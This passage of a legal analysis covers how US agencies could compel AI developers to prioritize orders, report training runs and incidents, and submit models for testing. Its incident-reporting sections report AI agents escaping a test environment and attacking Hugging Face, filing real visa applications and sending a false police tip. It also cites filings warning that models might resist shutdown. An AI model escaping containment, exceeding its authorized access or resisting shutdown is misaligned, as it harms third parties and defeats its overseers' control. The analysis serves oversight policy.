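| Defense contractor | DO | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Defense Department | New order | 0 | 1.44 | 6.84 |

Two accepted orders of equal rank can also conflict. The provider then fills them by delivery date, regardless of which arrived first, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Government's Power to Direct Priority of Deliveries* (2021). If that doesn't resolve the conflict, the provider has to ask the government for help.

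The government can use the priority power now to buy computing time from a cloud company. The power would be less useful against a developer that owned its data center and sold no computing time, because the developer could invoke the exception for its own use until Commerce overrode it.

### Allocation

A rated order puts one buyer ahead of others, while the allocation power lets officials decide how to distribute a whole supply. Section 101 gives the President this power over goods, services and facilities, and lets him use it "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defense requires.

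Commerce's regulations provide for several kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity, such as a tenth of a provider's GPUs, for rated orders the government expects to place. An allotment sets the maximum quantity of something that may go to a specific use. A directive requires a company to take or refrain from certain actions. Companies must accept and comply with allocation orders, with limited exceptions (eCFR, *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*).

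Lawyers disagree about when officials last used this power. Bullock and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no administration had used it since the end of the Cold War. But Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that both the Trump and Biden administrations used it during the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. He also describes an earlier use, when the government rationed aluminum and copper during the Korean War.

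The record supports him at least for 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 101 in April to bar exports of certain masks and gloves without its approval. But even by Rozenshtein's account, the power has been little used since the Korean War, and these precedents concern physical goods in short supply, not computing.

Bullock and colleagues describe how the government might stretch the Defense Production Act's allocation power into a partial licensing system. The Commerce Department would write requirements for AI developers and allocate scarce chips only to the companies that met them. They call this approach unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely.

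For such a scheme, the President would also have to find that the chips were scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without significantly disrupting the civilian market. Section 101(b) requires these findings only when the government controls the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, although the Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition for using Title I at all. Under the statute's wording, rationing chips across the industry would require the findings, but a single rated order for GPU-hours would not. With the findings, the government could arguably ration chips to supply a defense program, but using the shortage to justify licensing AI development would be much harder to defend.

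### Production and restriction

The DPA is a statute about restriction as well as production, contrary to what critics of President Biden's reporting order said. Every priority order restricts somebody, as when the developer in the example lost a third of its GPUs. The needs that Congress lists at the start of the Act include "the diversion of certain materials and facilities from ordinary use" to defense. Section 102 prohibits people from hoarding materials that the President designates as scarce, and FEMA's 2020 export ban was another prohibition.

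The critics' argument about purpose is stronger. In all these cases, officials restricted one use of a good to free it for another. The mask export ban kept masks for American hospitals, and copper rationing in the 1950s kept copper for weapons. Congress wrote of diversion *to* national defense purposes when the government could not otherwise meet its needs promptly. Bullock and colleagues likewise found that officials used the priority power in the pandemic to stimulate production, not to prevent or regulate it.

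A useful test for an AI order is whether a defense program receives the computing. If Commerce takes GPUs from a private training run and gives them to a military program, the order fits the Act's text and history. If Commerce leaves the GPUs idle to stop a dangerous training run, no defense program receives anything. Government lawyers would then have to argue that keeping the GPUs idle protects critical infrastructure, and that the phrase "upon such conditions" is broad enough to cover a prohibition. A judge applying the major questions doctrine would probably want clearer words from Congress.

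### The threat against Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised a different question because the government wanted to use a model, not to stop others from using it. Anthropic had sold its model Claude to the Pentagon under a contract that prohibited using it for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum that gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. He made his threat on February 24 and gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to agree.

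Hegseth does not seem to have said which part of the Act he meant. Rozenshtein thinks it was probably Title I, which he considers an enormous escalation from President Biden's use of the Act to request information. His analysis depends on whether the government would be asking for something Anthropic already sells, because officials can redirect an existing product much more easily than order a new one.

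The Pentagon would have had a strong case if it had wanted only faster access to Claude on the usual terms. Rozenshtein notes that agencies regularly use priority ratings for software and information technology services. The government can use the ratings this way now, but faster access alone would not have given Hegseth what he wanted.

He most likely wanted the same model without the contractual limits. The government could call this the same product on different terms, since the weights and capabilities would not change. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them, so the government would be ordering a new product.

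Commerce's rules help Anthropic. A supplier may refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and the rule against discrimination entitles the government only to the terms that comparable customers get. The Pentagon could not override a refusal on its own, because directives and allocation orders come from Commerce. With Commerce's help, it could override the refusal or use the allocation power, under which the President may distribute services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thinks this wording arguably favors the government, but he also quotes Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the memo, as saying that neither side has "a slam dunk."

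The government has an arguable legal case for its demand, and the allocation power is the better basis for it. But a court might ask why the government needed Anthropic in particular. According to Rozenshtein, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. Hegseth had also called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that national defense depends on its product.

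Dropping the contractual limits might not have been enough for the Pentagon, because developers also train models to refuse certain requests. It might therefore have demanded a retrained Claude, which Rozenshtein thinks looks much more like a new product. The government's best textual argument for requiring this is that the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have also taken the position that the government can make a company accept contracts for products it does not ordinarily make.

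James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has argued that the text does not go that far, and that Congress should state such a power clearly if it intends one. By default, Commerce's rules let a supplier refuse an order for "an item not supplied." Rozenshtein also draws a comparison with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. The comparison helps Anthropic only partly, because the FBI relied on a general procedural statute, while the DPA expressly grants a power to compel.

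Forced retraining is the weakest of the demands and only barely arguable. It also raises a free speech question that the contract dispute mostly does not. If choosing how a model should respond is an editorial decision, an order to remove its limits on weapons and surveillance could force Anthropic to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle extends. In addition, Section 101 excludes contracts of employment from the priority power, so officials could not use it to stop engineers from resigning.

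Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply with a formal order under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. He also thought Hegseth could succeed without winning in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. The lawsuits that followed concerned the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, so they did not settle what Title I allows.

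### Paying for production under Title III

Title III offers financial incentives, so it works only if a company wants the money. Section 301 covers guarantees for private loans, and section 302 covers direct government loans. Section 303 lets the government buy goods, commit to buying them later, or pay subsidies. For example, a purchase commitment can persuade a chip supplier to build a factory because the supplier knows it will have a customer.

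Before using section 303, the President must personally determine that the resource is essential to national defense and that the assistance is the most cost-effective and expedient way to fix the shortfall. The President or a delegated official must also notify Congress of the shortfall, and spending more than $50 million on it requires an act of Congress.

These safeguards are weaker in practice because the President can waive the determinations and the act of Congress during a national emergency, or whenever he decides that action is necessary to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense. Presidents use the waiver with some regularity, according to the Congressional Research Service. President Biden used it in February 2023, and President Trump used it in each of a series of energy determinations in April 2026.

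The DPA Fund, which pays for Title III, can carry over at most $750 million in unobligated money each year. This cap does not limit new appropriations. Since fiscal year 2020, Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027.

Presidents have already used Title III for parts of the AI supply chain. In March 2023, President Biden authorized spending on printed circuit boards and on advanced packaging, which assembles and connects chips. President Trump's April 2026 determinations covered energy projects, including natural gas pipelines, processing and storage. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest money was for a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York. These decisions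 show how broadly a President can define a shortage that matters for defense, though none of them regulated an AI developer.

The government has also used section 303 to become a shareholder. In July 2025, MP Materials, a rare earth mining company, announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which could make the department its largest shareholder. Section 303 does not explicitly mention equity, and some members of Congress have asked about the legal basis. H.R. 7688 would keep the government's stake in any company below 15 percent. Until Congress or a court sets a limit, officials could try the same approach with a chipmaker or an AI developer that wanted the investment.

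Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government could attach conditions to Title III contracts to support the tracking or licensing of AI hardware and models. A chip manufacturer might have to report its largest customers, or a data center operator might have to meet security standards and admit inspectors. A developer that accepted a subsidy could agree to have its models tested before release. These conditions are usable now against companies that sign, but the grade falls to "none" for developers that don't. The best-funded developers, whose models most interest the government, have the least reason to accept the conditions.

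## Requiring developers to report

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President demand information from "any person," and a developer cannot lawfully ignore the demand. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets him require reports and records, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony. He decides "in his discretion" what information he needs to administer the Act, and he does not have to declare an emergency or suspect anyone of wrongdoing. In 2003 Congress added that the power can be used for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

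Congress requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin, and to make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose its answers unless the President determines that withholding them would harm the national defense. If a company ignores a subpoena, a court can order it to comply and punish it for contempt if it still refuses. Anyone who willfully refuses to report faces the same criminal penalties as for disobeying a priority order, up to $10,000 in fines and a year in prison, as does any official who willfully leaks confidential answers.

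Section 705 gives the President this power for two years after the Act expires. But a note in the US Code also refers to the Act's general expiry provision, so a company could dispute any demand made after the Act lapses.

Most of the industry surveys BIS conducts under section 705 cover employment, supply chains, finances, production and research, according to a 2024 Federal Register notice. Each survey describes an industry at one moment. Before the recent boom, the bureau had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994, as Bullock and colleagues point out.

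### The reporting duty under Executive Order 14110

President Biden put section 705 to a new use in October 2023. In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, he directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly useful models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. The models also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

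Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process, who held the model weights, and how they guarded those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or faulty behavior. Anyone with a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. The Commerce Department would not say which companies had to comply, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, major developers and computing providers had sent in their first answers by September. The confidentiality rule covers those answers, so outsiders cannot judge how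 useful they were.

In September 2024, BIS proposed to make the survey a standing requirement. A company would have had to notify the bureau of any training run that used more than 10^26 operations. It would also have had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and internal connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, and BIS planned a separate survey for them.

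A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter of its plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about the subjects in the order and any other information about safety, reliability or national security risks. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

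BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Commerce kept its section 705 power, so it could send developers another survey without a new executive order.

### How long it takes to reach the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose these achieve 40 percent of their rated speed.

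- Operations per second: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 4 × 10^19
- Time to reach 10^26 operations: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

At 30 percent of rated speed, the run would take about 39 days. The cluster's theoretical maximum is exactly 10^20 operations per second, so adding one more chip would put the cluster itself over the proposed reporting threshold.

A run that reached the threshold in a month could do so between quarterly notifications. If the developer decided on April 20 to start the run on May 1, the run would reach the threshold around May 30, but the next notification would not be due until July 15. BIS would then have to send questions and could wait another 30 days for answers, by which time the developer might have released the model. If the developer had planned the run before April 15, it would have had to disclose it in advance. Large runs usually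 take months to prepare, so officials would probably have heard of most of them beforehand, but the rule did not guarantee it.

### Objections to the reports

A company that has to report can still train and sell its models, so the objection that the DPA is about production and not restriction has little force against a reporting duty. The government would find it harder to explain why it needs a model's safety test results to administer a statute about industrial production.

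BIS answered this in its proposed rule. It argued that manufacturers already use AI in aircraft, tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software, so the government needs to know whether the most capable models will be available, reliable and hard to hack. That reasoning supports most of the questions, but it is less convincing for those about tests of whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons. BIS argued that the results would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counteract such dangers. A judge might find this connection weak, but the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security, and the words "in his discretion" give the President some latitude.

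A better objection is that the survey has no end date. Bullock and colleagues call this unusual, because earlier surveys were conducted only once. They also quote President George H. W. Bush, who said in 1992 that using section 705 to survey companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. His remark does not bind a court, and the statute lets the President require "reports" without limiting their number. But officials must define the scope and purpose of each inquiry beforehand, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent questionnaire with a catch-all question. BIS could avoid most of this problem by sending a new survey, with its own stated purpose, whenever it needed one.

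Industry groups feared that government review would slow innovation, Axios reported, but the proposed rule did not require companies to wait for approval. BIS estimated that reporting would take all companies combined 5,000 hours a year, and thought that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If all 15 had reported, each would have spent about 330 hours a year on average, which is little for a company that can afford a training run that large.

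The government can therefore use section 705 for a one-time survey now. Its authority to impose a standing reporting duty like the one BIS proposed is arguable, since the bureau would first have to write a regulation and then defend its open-ended questions.

### Questions from the Federal Trade Commission

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act offers a second way to compel answers. It lets the Commission order companies to file annual or special reports and answer written questions about their business, conduct, practices and management. The Commission uses this power to study markets, so it does not need to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

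In January 2024, the FTC voted 3 to 0 to send such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and gave them 45 days to respond. It asked about the investments that tied cloud companies to AI developers, including how the partners made decisions about new products. The FTC could use the same procedure to ask about security breaches, safety tests or models that a developer uses only internally. Because the statute mentions annual reports, it could also repeat its questions every year.

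A 6(b) order only requires a company to answer questions. The Commission could not use one to delay a release or make a developer repair a dangerous model. The procedure is also unsuited to emergencies, since a 45-day deadline is longer than the training run in the example above.

The Commission used a different power, the civil investigative demand, for its 2026 inquiry into AI developers. These demands are subpoenas that the Commission uses to investigate possible violations of law, in this case consumer protection law. The Commission opened the inquiry in the summer and acknowledged it around the end of September. Two weeks later, a spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

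Further details come from Axios, not the agency. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The Commission also reportedly plans to make senior executives testify under oath.

Civil investigative demands can lead to a lawsuit, but the Commission needs a theory of how a company treated consumers unfairly or deceptively. A false safety claim in an advertisement would fit easily. A model that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers is harder to classify, although FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for hacks that result from their instructions. A dangerous model that the developer has never sold or described to customers would be harder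 still, so section 6(b) is the better tool for it. The Commission can already use both powers to ask questions.

### Incident reports

The subpoenas followed a series of incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) acted outside their instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that OpenAI and other developers later disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months after they occurred. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes one of Anthropic's cases, in which a model that was supposed to fill out a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications.

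In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, calling this a national security duty and not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays press reports of the statement, notes that those reports specified no sanctions and no way of monitoring compliance.

Like an executive order, such an announcement creates no legal duty by itself. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, seemed to treat the matter as unsettled on October 17. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that the group was still considering mandatory reporting requirements and had 120 days from October 4 to send its recommendations to the President. If the task force wants a binding rule without new legislation, section 705 is its best option. BIS could argue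 that officials need to know about incidents to judge whether defense contractors can rely on the models. Using section 705 this way is arguable, for the same reasons as the 2024 proposal.

So far the government has published only voluntary guidance. On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the guidance's new category of "control incident," in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. According to Hoefer, an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, and the agencies also want companies to report near-misses. Actions that an attacker tricks an agent into taking do not count.

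Companies have good reason to hesitate to report, because a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what the company knew and when. In November, task force officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Section 705 would solve only part of this problem, because it restricts disclosure but gives no immunity from prosecution. Congress removed an immunity provision for individuals in 1970.

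The White House has also obtained promises about audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies agreed in a voluntary September accord to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January. These commitments may produce better records, but they do not give the government a legal right to see them.

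State laws such as California's require developers to report some incidents, but California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

### Cyberattacks and securities filings

In 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which directs CISA to write a rule requiring companies in critical infrastructure sectors to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. Information technology is one of those sectors, so the rule could cover a large AI developer, depending on which companies CISA decides to include.

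CIRCIA is designed for victims of attacks. If thieves broke into a developer's network and copied its weights, the developer might have to report the theft. If the developer's own agent broke into another company's network, any duty to report would more naturally fall on the other company. CIRCIA could therefore arguably require developers to report attacks on them, but it is a poor basis for requiring reports about what their models do. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about digital threats but does not require them to share it. CNA reported in November that this law was due to expire in December.

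Securities law applies to developers that sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed for a public offering in October 2026 and devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings that models might resist being shut down or gain access to other companies' systems. Anthropic wrote these warnings to inform investors about what could happen, and an official could not use them to determine whether a particular model is dangerous.

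Securities law already requires public companies to keep disclosing facts that are material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule giving them four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material. But an alarming test result might not be material for a company as large as Alphabet, and private developers have no such continuing duty to disclose to the public.

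### Models in use inside a company

Officials would find it hardest to learn about internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models for work such as coding or research. The 2024 proposal would have required notice of large training runs and clusters, but a company would not have had to report giving an existing model new responsibilities inside its laboratory. It also left unclear whether several smaller training runs on the same model would count together toward the threshold.

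The government may most need information about how developers use their own models internally. Anthropic told investors that its models now contribute to its research and that progress could outpace its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

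Commerce could ask about internal deployment without that bill by including the question in a section 705 survey. For now, companies decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes. A legal duty would take some of that choice away, but developers can report only what they have noticed. When an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, the incident went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*.

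## Compelling tests before release

No federal agency has a clear power to make a developer submit a frontier model for testing before release. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act supports demands for existing test results and might also support inspecting the model itself, but no court has tested that reading. The government has so far relied on developers to volunteer their models for testing, and the June export restriction on Anthropic gave developers a reason to do so.

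### Four powers over a test

An official who can only demand existing test results cannot learn about risks the developer never tested for. Suppose a developer has finished a model and measured how well it breaks into computers, but not whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The official could demand the hacking results, but would need the power to order a test to learn about the pathogen risk.

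Even that may not be enough if the official distrusts the developer's testers or cannot share the test with them. Questions about nuclear weapons, for example, may draw on secrets that the developer's staff are not cleared to see. He then needs the power to obtain access to the model so that government testers can examine it. They might use it over the internet, visit the developer's premises or take a copy of the weights. Developers have most reason to resist handing over a copy, since a thief could then steal the weights from the government too.

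A developer that answered every question and gave every tester access could still legally release the model right away, unless the government also had the power to block release.

### Approval for medical devices and aircraft

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds all four powers over the riskiest medical devices, such as pacemakers. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer must apply for approval and include full reports of its studies. It must supply samples if the agency reasonably asks, or say where officials can test a device that is impractical to send. The agency can also require further studies. The manufacturer cannot legally sell the device until the FDA finds a reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, so withholding evidence only delays approval.

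The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has similar powers over aircraft. Before it certifies a new design, it must run the tests it considers necessary for safety or make the manufacturer run them. Airlines cannot fly an aircraft without a certificate of airworthiness.

Both agencies examine software, including AI, but only as part of a product that Congress told them to regulate. The FDA regulates devices intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and it judges intent largely by what the manufacturer claims. A company needs the FDA's permission to sell a program that finds tumors in X-rays, but if the program runs on a frontier model, that model's developer can still sell the model as a general assistant without permission. The FDA could refuse the X-ray program because it misses tumors, but it could not make the developer test whether the model writes malware. Likewise, the FAA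 could reject an autopilot, but that would give it no power over the model that the autopilot uses.

Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so an agency that wanted to test one would have to rely on broader statutes.

### Inspecting a model under the Defense Production Act

Ball and Frazier argue that section 705 does not allow the government to make a company hand over a model. They start from the Act's original purpose of making industry produce what the country needed for its defense. They describe Title VII, which contains section 705, as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the Act. On their reading, officials may use the information power to find weak points in supply chains, but reviewing models with little connection to a specific defense program falls outside that purpose.

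The contrary argument is that section 705 does allow the government to compel tests. It covers inspection of a company's "premises or property" as well as its records, and the weights on a developer's servers are its property. An inspector would learn almost nothing from reading trillions of numbers, so the only useful way to inspect a model is to run it. The connection to defense is also easier to show than Ball and Frazier suggest. As the Congressional Research Service notes, President Trump told officials in a June 5 security memorandum to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. An official could justify a test as a check on whether a product the armed forces depend on is reliable.

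This argument supports a visit to the developer's premises better than a demand for a copy of the weights. People usually inspect a thing where it is, and a copy would give the government a working version of the developer's main product. But the developer could refuse entry. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant when the owner objects, and the same rule would probably apply here.

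Section 705 gives weaker support for an order to run new tests than for an order to report existing results. Officials can demand reports, but a developer that has never run a particular test can truthfully report that it hasn't. The government could argue that its power under the section to require records also lets it require the tests needed to produce them. A judge might reply that requiring a company to record what it does is different from requiring it to run new tests.

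President Biden's order under the Act made developers report test results but did not make them submit models to the government. It is therefore a precedent only for the power to see results, although Ball and Frazier write that Biden used the Act to require testing of models.

Section 705 arguably allows a single inspection of one model on the developer's premises. A rule requiring government testing of every frontier model would be much more vulnerable to a challenge under the major questions doctrine. Section 705 also doesn't let officials delay a release, so the developer could launch the model before the inspectors had finished.

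### Unfair and deceptive practices

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices by most companies, whatever they make. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The Commission applied this test to data security. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment details of more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham argued that weak security was not an unfair practice, but the Third Circuit let the Commission's case go ahead in 2015, even though criminals had done the damage. By the same reasoning, a developer might act unfairly if it released a model without checking for an obvious danger and thieves then used it to empty bank accounts. The Commission would have to weigh that injury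 against the benefits of the release, which could be large for a widely used model.

Wyndham settled and agreed to annual security audits. The photo app Everalbum agreed in a 2021 settlement to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose cameras had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, agreed in 2023 to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and to assess the risks of later systems before using them. The last condition comes close to mandatory testing before release, but it binds only one company, which accepted it after the Commission accused it of harming customers. Such orders must also be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out an order to maintain reasonable data security because it was too vague to enforce.

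The Commission has some ways to act sooner. If it suspects a violation, it can issue investigative demands for electronic files and physical objects, so it might ask for access to a model. It can seek an injunction against a company that is "about to violate" the law, which might stop the release of a model the developer knew was dangerous, but it would need strong evidence about a product nobody had yet used. It can also write rules that define unfair practices and require steps to prevent them, but writing such rules usually takes years.

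In December 2025 the current Federal Trade Commission withdrew a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews. But the Commission's chairman has since suggested that developers should be held responsible for some hacks by their models.

| Power | Section 705 of the DPA | FTC Act |
|---|---|---|
| See results | Usable now, by survey | Usable now, by a section 6(b) order |
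| Order a test | Arguable, but weak | Usable as a remedy after a violation; otherwise arguable, by rule |
| Receive the model | Arguable, for inspection on the premises | Arguable, in an investigation |
| Block release | None | Arguable, by injunction in an extreme case |

### What developers have volunteered for

CAISI tests models under agreements that its parent agency signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when the unit was called the AI Safety Institute. The agreements give the government no power to block a release, and no statute establishes CAISI. On June 25, a House committee approved a bill that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

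Executive Order 14409 added a second route, under which several agencies develop classified tests of how well models perform in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They can also help officials choose those partners.

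The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, which describes the change as a compromise between officials worried about security and officials opposed to regulation. The order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens might never meet it.

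The clause against mandatory licensing, section 3(c), protects developers less than it seems to. It leaves officials' powers under other laws intact, and it does not mention compulsory tests that leave the developer free to release the model whatever the result. Developers also could not sue to enforce the clause, because under section 5(c) the order creates no enforceable rights for anyone.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the arrangement because the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centers assess the tests and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners.

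The government went beyond the order's plan before the framework was finished. On June 26, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The order provides for early access and help in choosing partners, but it contains no provision for officials to decide when the public gets a model. In their statements, neither OpenAI nor Altman cited a law that required the delay.

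A White House official confirmed that the framework was ready by August 3 but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Most of what outsiders know comes from press reports. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government would keep models in high-security environments, log everyone who had access, and involve officials from several offices in each review. Companies not invited to the White House's August 4 briefing did not know what the framework contained. The order requires officials to classify the benchmarking process but not the framework. Asked about this, an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that unclassified material did not have to be broadcast to everyone.

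Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about these gaps, Sen. Warner's office (2026) announced on August 4. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Sen. Schiff's office, they asked what process and standards officials use to decide that a model is risky enough to restrict. The White House still had not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the developers have to disclose a review or its results. Altman said OpenAI had submitted its next model, Astra, and called the process "productive."

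### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the President's preferred name for AI. The accord appears to have no legal force. It calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what models can do, with cyberattacks among its main concerns, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*

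The FTC could still act against a company that broke its promises if the company misled its customers, for example by advertising that outside reviewers had checked its model when they had not. But the FTC would be enforcing the ban on deception rather than the accord, so a company could avoid the problem by openly withdrawing from the accord.

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 in a social media post. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, alongside FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces the post, which cites no statute. The group can coordinate agencies and advise the President without statutory authority, but it would need that authority to give a developer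 an order.

The group's members can use only the powers they hold in their regular jobs. For example, Ferguson's agency can investigate companies, and Michael's department can set terms in its contracts. None of the group's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which holds the section 705 power and administers export controls. Under its charter, the group is to recommend stronger federal responses "under existing authorities," according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The group's recommendations are due around February 1, 2027, in a report that will also cover standards for advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports Representative Trahan's objection that the initiative lacks a lasting strategy authorized by Congress.

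### Licensing in disguise or cooperation

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the voluntary system is in effect a licensing system. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that the export restriction on Anthropic threatens every developer that might refuse. He thinks secrecy makes this worse, because officials could give one political party's committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other, or demand changes to a model's political content, without the public finding out. He does not oppose all government control, and accepts that the action against Anthropic's Mythos may have been legitimate.

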